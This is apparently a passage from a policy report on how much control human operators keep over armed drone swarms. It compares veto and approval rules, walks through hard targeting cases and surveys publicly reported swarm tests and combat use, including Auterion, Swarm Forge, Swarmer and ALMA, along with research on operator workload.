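Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) illustrate the veto with two imaginary weapons, A and B, in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. For both, a human first helps to frame the selection of targets, and the weapon then picks the specific target. An operator can override only Weapon B, and has very little time to do so. They ask whether a human really controls Weapon B, and they found no specific guidelines in US policy on how an operator should use an override.

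The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes operator-supervised weapons. That seems right because the machine still chooses the target, although a person's ability to stop the strike affects who is responsible for it.

An example shows how much the default can matter. In the box with 10 launchers and 100 harmless vehicles, a leader working alone would list, on average, eight launchers and five harmless vehicles. Suppose the operator has time to check only six of these 13 entries, picked at random, and judges all six correctly.

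| Rule | Launchers attacked | Harmless vehicles attacked |
|---|---:|---:|
| The swarm strikes only what the operator approves | 3.7 | 0 |
| The swarm strikes unless the operator vetoes | 8 | 2.7 |

The two rules give different results only for the seven vehicles that nobody looked at. If the operator had time for all 13, the results would be the same. A veto therefore gives the operator nearly as much control as an approval when targets are few and slow to develop, but almost none when many come at once. A commander might prefer the veto because more than half of the launchers on the list survive under the approval rule.

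A veto also has to arrive in time. If the screen shows a ten-second countdown and a stop order takes four seconds to pass through the swarm leader to the follower, the operator has six seconds to issue it. Verbruggen notes that swarms can take quite some time to reach the state a command calls for, because the drones have to coordinate first.

Requiring a person to approve an attack doesn't guarantee that they think about it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's statement that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little, if any, judgment. They also point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's decision even when it is wrong. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in civil emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends partly on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty,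 and whether they can contest and override the system. The same approve button can appear beside three icons labeled "launcher" or three recent photographs, but only the photographs give the operator a basis for disagreeing.

### UNIDIR's argument for swarm-level control

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, writing for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), make an influential argument that direct control of the individual robots in a swarm is both impossible and counterproductive, so human involvement has to shift increasingly to the swarm as a whole to remain effective. Scharre drew nearly the same conclusion in 2015.

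The premise that people can't control a swarm directly is sound as a claim about steering, but only when there are far fewer operators than drones. With about one operator per drone, as in Operation Spider's Web, people can steer them directly. One person or a small crew seems unable to steer a large group, such as the swarms of up to 250 robots that DARPA has considered. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, explains that a person giving inputs one after another can't choose routes, resolve collisions and restore broken radio links for every aircraft before the situation changes again.

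The evidence that direct control is counterproductive is more mixed. It comes partly from research on "neglect benevolence", the idea that a swarm sometimes does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a field to find 40 colored targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together, so it helped to keep the group from splitting up. Each person tried the task with no communication delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

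| Condition | Average commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Average targets found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

People who had to wait gave fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Each new heading command brought back errors in the robots' sense of direction, which took time to average out. But the people who intervened most also found the most targets. People using the predictive display found almost as many, a difference that was not statistically significant, while giving about a third fewer commands. The experiment suggests that fewer, better-timed commands can work about as well as frequent ones.

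In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear dynamical systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to intervene. For some swarms, then, a command can do more good if it comes later.

The experiment and the proof both concern steering. Approving or rejecting a target doesn't turn 40 robots around or disturb their formation. The drones may have to circle while they wait for an answer, but that delay is a different problem, which a commander can weigh separately.

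The conclusion that involvement must shift to the whole swarm therefore follows for movement, but not for the choice of targets. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list target identification with formation, spacing and flight paths among the tasks for which a swarm has to rely on algorithms. Their premises support this for the other three tasks. Target identification would need its own argument, because the number of steering decisions grows with the number of drones, while the number of target decisions grows with the number of targets. A person who sends drones against three vehicles has three targets to approve, whether the swarm has 24 drones or 240.

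In Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's own example, a person still picks the target, and they accept that targeting missions may require contact with an operator for legal, political or operational reasons. *GURU* also moves the person from piloting to setting intent and constraints, handling exceptions and giving authorization. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's argument doesn't prove that people have to give up choosing targets once they use swarms, and they don't claim it does.

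The case for class approval is stronger when there are many targets that soon move. If 20 launchers come out of hiding and will be gone in two minutes, an operator has six seconds for each, and class approval starts to look like the only way to hit them all. But the difficulty comes from the number and speed of the targets, and an operator would also face it with 20 separate drones and no swarm software. In practice, large swarms and large numbers of targets often go together, since armies want large swarms partly to attack many things at once.

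Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command." They consider the first phrase too limiting because it assumes that people micromanage machines with little autonomy. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants a person to steer every drone, but many advocates of human control don't want that. Kayser and Pletsch, who want a treaty that requires human control, ask that users understand what will trigger the weapon, understand the surroundings, and be able to limit the area, duration and types of target. Those conditions could permit class approval if the limits were tight enough, though Kayser and Pletsch would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Choosing "command" over "control" also doesn't settle how specific an order must be, because a commander could name three vehicles or tell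 the swarm to clear the area.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a launcher drives out of a barn in minute 12, after the approval. Under class approval, the swarm may attack it at once, although nobody knew it existed when the commander gave the order. Being able to attack at once is the best military argument for class approval, since the launcher may fire or disappear while a person is still looking at it. Under list approval, the launcher is off limits until someone adds it to the list. The swarm could propose adding it and wait, as CODE's aircraft did with their recommendations. Under strike approval, the operator has to review each strike anyway, so the late arrival makes little difference. Under result approval, the swarm may attack the launcher, and perhaps the barn too if its software classifies the barn as part of the air defenses.

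Decoys are a bigger problem when the machines pick the targets. Under class approval, an inflatable launcher only has to fit the target profile, and ten of them could use up half of the 20 warheads. Kayser and Pletsch mention a test in which marines avoided detection by hiding in boxes or doing somersaults, and a 3-D printed turtle that software classified as a gun. People fall for decoys too, but often for different ones, so a decoy that has to fool both the software and the operator needs to be better. Staff who prepare a target list may also have hours to notice that a "launcher" never moves. The worst outcome is possible under result approval, where the swarm also determines when the job is done. It might destroy ten decoys and report that the air defenses are gone, and pilots would then fly toward working missiles.

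The enemy may also shoot down a drone on its way to an approved target. According to a Turkish newspaper report that Kayser and Pletsch cite, other Kargu drones take over the task if one fails. If the operator approved a strike by drone 14 specifically, a strike by drone 9 strictly needs a new approval. If the operator approved a list of targets, the approval covers the substitution because it was for the target and not the drone. But if drone 9 carries a larger warhead or arrives six minutes later, the staff's estimate of civilian harm no longer applies. List approval works better if each target has its own limits on warhead and time that apply to any drone that takes over. Under class or result approval, the swarm may also pull drone 9 away from another target, and no person decides which target matters more.

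In the last case, an ambulance stops beside an approved launcher in minute 19. Better target recognition alone won't help, because all five drones already identify the launcher correctly and every composition rule gives the right answer. Only its surroundings have changed. With strike approval, the operator can see the ambulance if the picture is recent and wide enough. With list approval, the person judged the launcher when the road was empty, and with class or result approval, nobody judged this launcher's surroundings.

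It would be worth programming the drones at every level to hold off near any vehicle with a red cross or red crescent. That wouldn't protect an unmarked pickup carrying wounded people, and someone would still have to decide how long to wait before the launcher fires. A veto helps only if someone is watching that screen in minute 19. Combining list approval with a last look at each target shortly before the strike is more dependable. Three launchers would require three looks, and nobody would have to steer a drone.

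## Who picks the targets in swarms that have been tested or used

No public account of a test or a battle clearly shows a swarm leader choosing a target and sending other drones to hit it without a person's approval. In the most detailed accounts, a person picked the target or approved one that software had proposed, and the drones controlled their own flight. Many other accounts omit who chose or approved the target, and most of those come from companies selling the software or from the military paying for it.

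### Three older American programs

In October 2016, the US military flew 103 Perdix drones inside a set box of airspace over California. The Pentagon said the swarm had no leader. The drones were unarmed, so nobody had to pick targets.

In DARPA's CODE program, aircraft recommend actions and a supervisor accepts or rejects them. CODE is a more useful precedent because DARPA also tested it without reliable communications. According to DARPA's announcement of a 2018 test, a human commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The aircraft then searched for planned and unexpected targets and carried out mock attacks on them, in scenarios without communications or satellite navigation. The commander can hardly have approved each unexpected target, so the aircraft probably selected those themselves. If so, the program used strike approval when communications worked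 and something close to class approval when they didn't.

DARPA's later OFFSET program aimed to let one person steer 250 drones through a mock city, as Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains. The swarm would map the alleys and send back a three-dimensional model, which involves no decision to attack. Researchers also used OFFSET to study operators' workload. The same article describes US work on bombs that communicate to divide targets among themselves, rehearsed in a simulator called Colosseum. This is task assignment, like the auction among three drones, and it doesn't show who drew up the list of targets.

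### Five marks on a tank

The clearest description of a lead drone at work is by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who watched a demonstration on a Maryland farm by Auterion, a drone software company. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells her article in Ukrainian.

Five small quadcopters carrying chalk in place of explosives took off and formed a V. Their target, a working British tank from the Cold War, stood at the other end of the field. The operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera on a handheld screen and selected five patches of pixels on the tank, one for each drone. The operator then flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button. After that, each drone steered itself toward its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They flew the last 200 meters and hit the side of the tank one after another.

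The lead drone supplied the picture, and the operator chose the target and the points of impact. This is strike approval, except that one button released five drones. The strike also came soon after the approval. At 20 meters per second, a plausible speed for a small quadcopter, the drones would have reached the tank in about ten seconds.

The operator's choice still depended on what one camera could see. The operator would have needed a second drone's picture to know whether someone was standing behind the tank. A leader that selects no targets can therefore affect the decision, because its position determines what the operator sees before pressing the button.

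Auterion had carried out a live-explosive test with three drones seven months earlier, at Camp Blanding in Florida. The drones hit three separate targets. According to Auterion (2026), a single operator assigned the objectives and authorized the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. The strikes are well documented because the Pentagon released a video, but the description of the operator's role comes from the company. Auterion called the setting "operationally realistic", though the targets were inflatable tanks.

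An earlier Auterion demonstration, in Munich in December 2025, is harder to classify. DroneXL (2025) reports that eight short-range attack drones and two fixed-wing drones from three manufacturers struck together, guided by "human operators". All ten worked from a shared set of targets, but the report doesn't identify who compiled it.

### The white pickups

The Florida strike was a preview of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for swarm software with 27 selected participants. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for at least four drones in the air at once, software from more than one vendor, and decentralized control, so that the loss of one drone doesn't stop the rest. The Pentagon wanted "minimal operator intervention" but also "meaningful human command". Both phrases would fit a swarm that needs human approval for every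 strike or one that needs none after launch.

In the June 2026 trial, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations, but human commanders rejected the proposals. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the drones had probably fallen back on earlier training, in which they had learned to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert.

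This is the most informative episode in the public record, even though the account comes from one unnamed official. The software misidentified the vehicles and proposed targets outside the permitted area. Under class approval, a boundary that the drones reliably obeyed would have protected these pickups, but not if they had been parked 200 meters farther in. The people who reviewed the proposals helped, but a majority vote among the drones might not have if they had all learned from the same pictures of the same desert.

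The official described commanders as between being in the loop and being out of it, because the swarm can find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirms the choice. If the swarm has to wait for that confirmation, the commander is in the loop. The vaguer label matters because someone could later let the swarm attack unless a commander vetoes the target, and keep the same label.

Swarm Forge also calls for "in-field learning", which would let the swarm adjust its confidence thresholds and target categories during a mission. A threshold is the level of certainty the software needs before it calls something a target. Suppose a new setting raises a leader's recognition of real launchers from 80% to 90% and its false identifications from 5% to 12%. In the box with 10 launchers and 100 harmless vehicles, the leader would on average list nine launchers and 12 harmless vehicles, up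 from eight and five. The same order from the commander would then permit attacks on more objects. The Pentagon wants the operator to have "dynamic" control over target recognition, which would help much more if the operator must approve such changes than if the operator can only reverse them afterward.

The same official said that by August 2026 the Pentagon had not found one company that could do everything it wanted, and that it expected to combine the work of several. That could make it harder to trace who was responsible for selecting a target. One company's software might identify a vehicle, another's might assign a drone to it, and a third's might present the result to the operator.

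### The Orchestrator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has a separate program for the operator's software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which lets one person direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. NextGenDefense reports that it must work with existing military vehicles and without access to cloud data. The competition to build it began in January 2026. The Pentagon's November 19 announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), quotes a Navy SEAL who helps run the effort as saying it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

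The announcement explains how operators will "task, manage and understand" the vehicles, but not whether they will choose the targets. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends. Until then, the Orchestrator is evidence that the US military wants one person to direct many machines, but it doesn't show which decisions that person will make.

The same is true of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer is to lead it, and the target date for setting it up is October 1, 2027. The Pentagon needs legislation to create it. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) calls for sending President Trump a choice of commander by January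 7, 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities already available if Congress doesn't act.

Despite its name, the command has an approved mission that is mostly about supply, bringing the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The published mission doesn't give it authority to approve strikes. Even if other commanders keep that authority, the new command could influence how they use it, because whoever buys the software can help set its defaults, including whether a swarm waits for an answer before it strikes. The memo also directs the military services to set up career fields for robotics, which will affect who the operators are and how much they know about the software.

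### A relay in Oklahoma

Shield AI, another American company, tested a group of drones in Oklahoma. One of its V-BAT drones climbed high and relayed communications for Hornets, fast attack drones made by Destinus. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) gives the company's account at third hand, through a Ukrainian news agency and a defense blog.

The team loaded only a general mission plan before takeoff. During the flight, the company's Hivemind software recalculated routes and reassigned targets among the drones without human intervention. The V-BAT passed the new tasks and coordinates to the Hornets.

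It is unclear from the account whether people chose all the targets. They did if the mission plan listed every target and the software only reassigned them, but if the software could add a target during the flight, it selected that one. It is also unclear whether the V-BAT made the assignments, since Hivemind can run on several aircraft and the V-BAT may only have relayed messages. On the evidence, the V-BAT was a relay, and some part of the group assigned tasks.

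The Pentagon has also picked Hivemind for LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes Shield AI's promise that the software will let LUCAS "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", while one operator commands the swarm. These claims can both be true if the operator approves a class of targets or a result and the drones do the rest, or if the drones decide only how to fly. Shield AI planned a demonstration for fall 2026.

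### European swarms and one Swedish drone

European companies have shown several swarms with a single operator, mostly without explaining how the swarms would attack. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of 10 Saab quadcopters on reconnaissance, flying over snowy forests and sending pictures to operators on the ground. Thales of France has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to put a group of drones under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The public description of SwarmMaster doesn't cover how targets are chosen.

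The Finnish company Patria is more specific about SWARMR, which it demonstrated at a Finnish training area in December 2026. *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes Scout drones for reconnaissance and Striker drones for attack. One operator directs them, and a person approves every engagement. That would be strike approval, or list approval if one "engagement" can cover several targets. But the event was closed (Singsit, 2026, *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland*), so outsiders have only the company's account. It is also unclear whether a Scout suggests the targets that the person approves.

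The strongest example of a machine choosing a target in a recent test involves a single drone rather than a swarm. In January 2026, a small drone called ALMA, made by BAE Systems and running software from the Swedish company Scaleout, flew over a test range in Sweden. It detected several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that people defined the mission, set its limits and started the system. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but never intervened.

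*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. ALMA therefore worked under class approval, with a safety pilot who could veto. People decided where it could look and what it should prioritize, and the drone decided which object to hit. This account comes mainly from Scaleout, and BAE's press release about the event didn't mention the strike.

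The two parts of a swarm leader that selects targets now exist separately. ALMA picked a target itself, and Auterion's software sent five drones to points that a person had marked on one drone's picture. Replacing the person's marks with ALMA's choice would produce such a leader. Making this work reliably could be hard, as the white pickups suggest, but it wouldn't require a new kind of machine.

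### Swarmer's drones in Ukraine

The best evidence of swarms in combat concerns the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used its software in attacks for most of the past year. Analysts called this the first known routine use of swarm technology in war. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* and *Drone Swarms Go to War* both summarize the Journal's report, so they don't independently confirm it. The main sources are an anonymous Ukrainian officer and the company.

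The officer's unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and there are reports of attacks with eight. In a standard attack on a Russian trench, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The operator sets the area to search and orders the attack once the drones have found a target. The scout plans the route, and the bombers time their drops by distance, battery charge and remaining munitions.

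A person therefore approves an attack on a target that a drone has already found. This is much more control than the phrase "autonomous swarm" suggests. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator orders strikes on targets "marked in video from the reconnaissance drone", but either a person or the software could be marking them. If the software marks them, the reconnaissance drone proposes targets for the bombers. That would be the closest any drone in combat is publicly known to have come to selecting targets as a leader, though the operator still has to approve them.

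Swarmer rejects the word "leader". Its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Kryzhanivska (2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*) that in a true swarm every drone has full information about the others and can decide without a leader. That may accurately describe the software's architecture, but a drone that plans the route for two others is leading their movement, even if another drone could take over.

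The operator chooses the target, but the drones also determine when the attack is over and, largely, how much force to use. The bombers keep attacking until they recognize that the target has been destroyed, and each may carry as many as 25 bombs, so one order could lead to anywhere from one explosion to 50. The operator can abort, but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a restriction meant to limit enemy interference. If a reason to stop comes up at a random moment, the operator waits 30 seconds on average, and at most a minute, to send the order, and several bombs could fall in that time.

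The quotation that best sums up this arrangement has an uncertain source. *Drone Swarms Go to War* attributes "You set the target and they do the rest" to the officer, while Straight Arrow News attributes nearly the same words to Kupriienko. An officer would be describing what a unit does, but Kupriienko, as a chief executive, may be describing what the product is supposed to do.

In Kupriienko's own example from 2026, which is a case of class approval, the machines decide more. Ten drones are ordered to find and strike tanks or electronic warfare systems somewhere in a designated area. He compares this to a "kill box", a military term for an area in which forces may attack targets with little further coordination, and argues that whoever assigns the task must make sure there are no civilians there. The example was hypothetical, but Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing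 its software for groups of ten or more small attack drones.

He also said that an operator can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". This seems to conflict with the abort command in the 2025 reports. He may have meant that nobody can take over the controls of each failing drone, which is true and much less alarming than being unable to stop the swarm. A buyer should ask which he meant.

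Claims about the scale of combat use also need care. Straight Arrow News mentions more than 10,000 missions, while Kryzhanivska reports more than 100,000 by spring 2026. Neither number shows how many missions were group attacks, and Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines. Swarmer listed its shares on Nasdaq in March 2026, so it has good reason to favor the larger count. Kupriienko acknowledged that cooperation among autonomous drones was not yet widespread.

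### Other drones in Ukraine

Much of what companies call autonomy in Ukraine involves drones that attack individually. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with its technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes there. Only hundreds used automatic target recognition, in which software helps identify the target. In most of the others, "autonomous" probably means that the drone flew itself after a person locked it onto a target. Meier also said a human commander always checks a target that the software has found and chosen, although the technology could already work without this check. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment on the claims.

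The value of that check depends on what the commander or pilot can see. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Martyshchenko quotes a remark praising software that detects a target a kilometer away and puts a square around it when the person may not yet see it. A pilot who approves the target at that distance is trusting the software instead of waiting for a clearer picture to check it.

Auterion's drones have so far attacked alone, but they may soon attack in swarms. Janes reported in April 2026 that thousands of planned drones, built on airframes made by Airlogix, will be able to run Auterion's swarm software. Units may not use the software, and if they do, the drones may not select the targets.

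The drone groups that Ukraine's government has described in most detail carry cargo. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes for the whole group. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control of each in the final minutes. If an armed version worked the same way, a person would control every strike, because the operator would be flying each drone manually at the end.

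### Russia, Israel and China

Russia's V2U attack drone is a better candidate for a swarm than the mass drone attacks that journalists often call swarms. Ukrainian specialists found no parts for operator control in the V2U. If they are right, people made their last decision before launch and each drone chose its target in flight, without a leader. The evidence comes from Russia's enemy, but it rests on captured hardware, which is stronger evidence than a sales video. It is hard to tell from the hardware whether one V2U would follow another toward a target or choose its own. Russia's repeater drones relay signals, and there is no public evidence that they assign tasks or select targets.

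Israel may have used a swarm in combat before Ukraine did. New Scientist reported in 2021 that the Israeli army had used one in Gaza that May to locate, identify and attack Hamas militants. Public reports didn't establish whether soldiers approved each target or what a lead drone did, if there was one. Later Israeli evidence is even thinner. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* covers a manufacturer's claim that one operator controlled several drones, but the claim is about flying them, not attacking with them. Israel also has the Harpy, one of the oldest weapons that choose their own targets. It has been in service since the 1990s, and a single Harpy can find and attack radar emitters without a person selecting them.

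China has shown large swarms but disclosed little about how people control them. The state-owned company CETC flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it released video of attack drones launching from tubes on a truck and a helicopter. Neither demonstration showed who would pick the targets.

Chinese military writing offers hints about intentions. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study for CNAS, Elsa Kania found that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for humans to make many of the decisions. Theorists in other countries have made the same prediction, and an essay about future war is poor evidence of what a particular drone does today. Such writing doesn't establish whether Chinese swarms select their own targets.

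### What the lead drones did

The table sets out the main cases. "Not stated" means that the public accounts discussed above leave the point open.

| System | Drones | What the person did | What a lead drone did | Who or what chose the target | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | Set the task and a box of airspace | No leader | No targets | Military |
| CODE, 2018 | Up to 6 real, 24 simulated | Set objectives; approved actions when in contact | Not stated | A person when in contact; probably the aircraft otherwise | Military |
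| OFFSET | Goal of 250 | Steered the group | Not stated | No real attacks | Military, press |
| Auterion, Munich | 10 | "Guided" the drones | Not stated | Not stated | Trade press |
| Auterion, Florida | 3 | Assigned objectives, authorized force | Not stated | Operator | Maker, with military video |
| Auterion, Maryland | 5 | Marked five points, pressed one button | Supplied the picture | Operator | Reporter who was present |
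| Swarm Forge, June 2026 | At least 4 required | Confirmed or rejected proposals | Not stated | Drones proposed, commanders decided | Unnamed Pentagon official |
| Shield AI, Oklahoma | Not stated | Loaded a general plan | Relayed messages | Not stated; software reassigned targets | Maker, at third hand |
| Saab | 10 | Received video | Not stated | No attack shown | Trade press, from a video |
| Thales SwarmMaster | Not stated | One operator controls the group | Not stated | Not stated | Trade press |
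| Patria SWARMR | Not stated | Approves every engagement | Not stated | A person approves; who proposes is not stated | Investor site, from the maker's pitch |
| ALMA | 1 | Set limits, started it, stood by | Not a swarm | The drone | Mainly the software's maker |
| Swarmer in Ukraine | Usually 3, up to 8 | Set the search area, ordered the attack | Scouted and planned the route | Operator, possibly from software's proposals | Officer and maker, through the press |
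| Russian V2U | Not stated | Prepared it before launch | Apparently no leader | Apparently each drone | Ukrainian specialists, from captured drones |
| Israel, Gaza, 2021 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Press |
| CETC, China, 2017 | 119 | Not stated | Not stated | No attack shown | Maker |

There is public evidence of a lead drone in only three of these swarms. Auterion's lead drone supplied a picture, Shield AI's V-BAT relayed messages, and Swarmer's scout planned a route and perhaps proposed targets. In the two cases where machines most likely chose targets, CODE without communications and the V2U, there is no sign that one drone chose for the others. A machine leader that picks targets for the other drones is a realistic design, but nobody has publicly shown one in use.

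That is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies have little reason to publish the settings that matter most. Lockheed Martin, for instance, advertises a "fully autonomous collaborative swarm mission" without explaining what a person approved. An army could check with a cheap test: give the swarm a list of three vehicles, park a fourth of the same type in the box without telling the operator, and see whether the drones ignore it, refer it to the operator or attack it.

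## How well one operator can supervise a swarm

In most of the swarms that companies and armies have described in any detail, an operator approves the target or can stop the attack. That authority means little if the operator has no time to look at the target, can't tell what the swarm is doing, or accepts whatever the software proposes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that operators may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. Research on operators partly supports this worry, but most of it is about moving robots around, with very little on deciding what they may destroy.

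### Fan-out and the 24 strikes

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can handle. A rough formula is the time a robot can work alone before it does noticeably worse, divided by the time each interaction takes, plus one. Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 5 seconds. While one drone flies alone, the operator has time for 12 others, so the fan-out is 60 / 5 + 1 = 13.

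| Time a drone can work alone | Time per interaction | Fan-out |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 13 |
| 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 7 |
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 4 |
| 600 seconds | 5 seconds | 121 |

An operator who can handle 13 drones can handle only 7 if it takes an extra 5 seconds to remember what each one was doing. If the drones can work alone for ten minutes, the number rises from 13 to 121, even though the operator works no faster.

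Published figures differ widely for this reason. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that performance can drop substantially once a person supervises more than about three robots. Other researchers report success with 100. Both can be right if the robots need different amounts of help. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) calls a universal limit impractical because the workable number depends so much on the task, the interface and the swarm's behavior.

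Fan-out is also a poor guide to how many strikes an operator can review, because many strikes can need approval at once. Suppose 24 armed drones reach their targets within one minute, and the operator needs 10 seconds to review each strike. The reviews take 240 seconds and the operator has 60, so 18 of the 24 strikes get no review. If the same strikes were spread evenly over half an hour, the reviews would take up 13% of the operator's time.

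The operator could start the reviews early. If the strikes were evenly spaced through the minute, the reviews would have to start three minutes before the minute began, and the first approval would be nearly three minutes old when the drone struck. Four operators could also share the work, but that would give up some of the staff savings that make swarms attractive.

Changing the order in which an operator reviews targets has limited benefit. Sycara (2016) reports that, in an experiment on robots with faults such as a frozen camera, scheduling the operator's attention could improve performance, and dealing with the shortest jobs first got the most done. In a queue of targets, the obvious ones take the least time to review, so this rule would leave the doubtful vehicles until last, when time is running out.

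### One person and 100 robots

The best field evidence comes from DARPA's OFFSET program. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

In November 2021, two operators, mostly taking turns, directed small drones and ground vehicles through an Army training town. They wore virtual-reality headsets and gave commands such as "survey this building" to whole groups. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room, and software used the readings to estimate their workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, exceeded the overload threshold. The longest period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

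This is good evidence that a trained person can keep a very large group of robots moving. But both operators had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so a soldier with a few weeks of training might do much worse. The total of 100 also depends partly on simulated vehicles. In the shift that official visitors watched, the operator sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones.

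The study provides less evidence about approving attacks. The targets were printed tags that software looked up in a list, so the study didn't test whether robots would mistake a civilian truck for a launcher. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors could raise the operator's workload. They also couldn't measure visual workload, because their eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so they used values from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Reviewing pictures of targets would presumably increase visual workload more than any other kind.

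In earlier exercises, the team had tried live video and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and the robots often lost contact. An operator needs a recent picture of each target to approve a strike, and those links couldn't have reliably provided one.

The single operator also had help from team members who changed batteries, watched for safety and told the operator which tasks to assign. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by a different OFFSET team, describes five human roles. That team's operator turned the mission plan into instructions for the swarm, reported what the swarm found and made recommendations to a separate commander. This arrangement seems closer to how an army would work, and it means the commander, who has the authority, depends on what the operator chooses to report.

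Overload was unevenly spread around the 3% average. While the visitors watched and the team tried to keep as many robots as possible moving, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5% for the rest of that shift. An operator overloaded for 3% of a 30-minute attack would be overloaded for less than a minute, but 24 strikes could be due in that minute.

The operators found supervision hardest when they had to choose individual vehicles by hand. One felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software's automatic choices, in one case because it might launch real drones near the safety crew when the operator wanted only simulated ones. The same operator described "flying blind" when the position data on the display was half a minute or more out of date.

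On one windy day, older drones began falling from the sky while the display was receiving no position data. Teammates asked the operator to recall them. The operator had undisputed authority to do so, but couldn't issue the command for several minutes, until the data came back.

A low workload isn't always a good sign, because it may mean that other people made the important decisions before takeoff. In Engineering Out Loud's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explains that launching a prepared mission plan hardly changed the workload, because the operator only had to press a button. One operator told the researchers that there was no real way to amend the plan when new intelligence arrived, so the operators issued separate commands. Adams, who was talking about civil uses such as delivery drones, called the results a first step and not "a final solution".

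### Seeing what the swarm is doing

Operators need to know what the swarm is doing before they can correct it. According to Verbruggen, they often judge a swarm by its visible shape and movement, which don't always show how well it is performing. If the drones are deciding something by consensus, people can't easily see how close the drones are to agreeing.

Hunt and colleagues tested a simpler skill. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colors crossing a screen. One drone disappeared partway through, and participants had to name its color and rate their mental workload. In one experiment, 16 people saw groups of 4 to 20 drones, and the group size stayed the same or changed by two between clips. In another, 18 people saw groups of 8 to 24, and the group size changed by up to 16.

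After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to report at least as much workload as when the group had been that size all along. After a small increase, they tended to report the same or less. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight drones, but accuracy then fell after increases and improved after decreases.

If these modest effects carry over to combat, an operator who loses two drones to enemy fire won't feel immediate relief, and one who suddenly takes over another squad may miss things. Hunt and colleagues note that software could often report a missing drone automatically. Noticing that an ambulance has stopped beside a launcher is harder to automate, and their experiments didn't test it.

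### Steering through leaders

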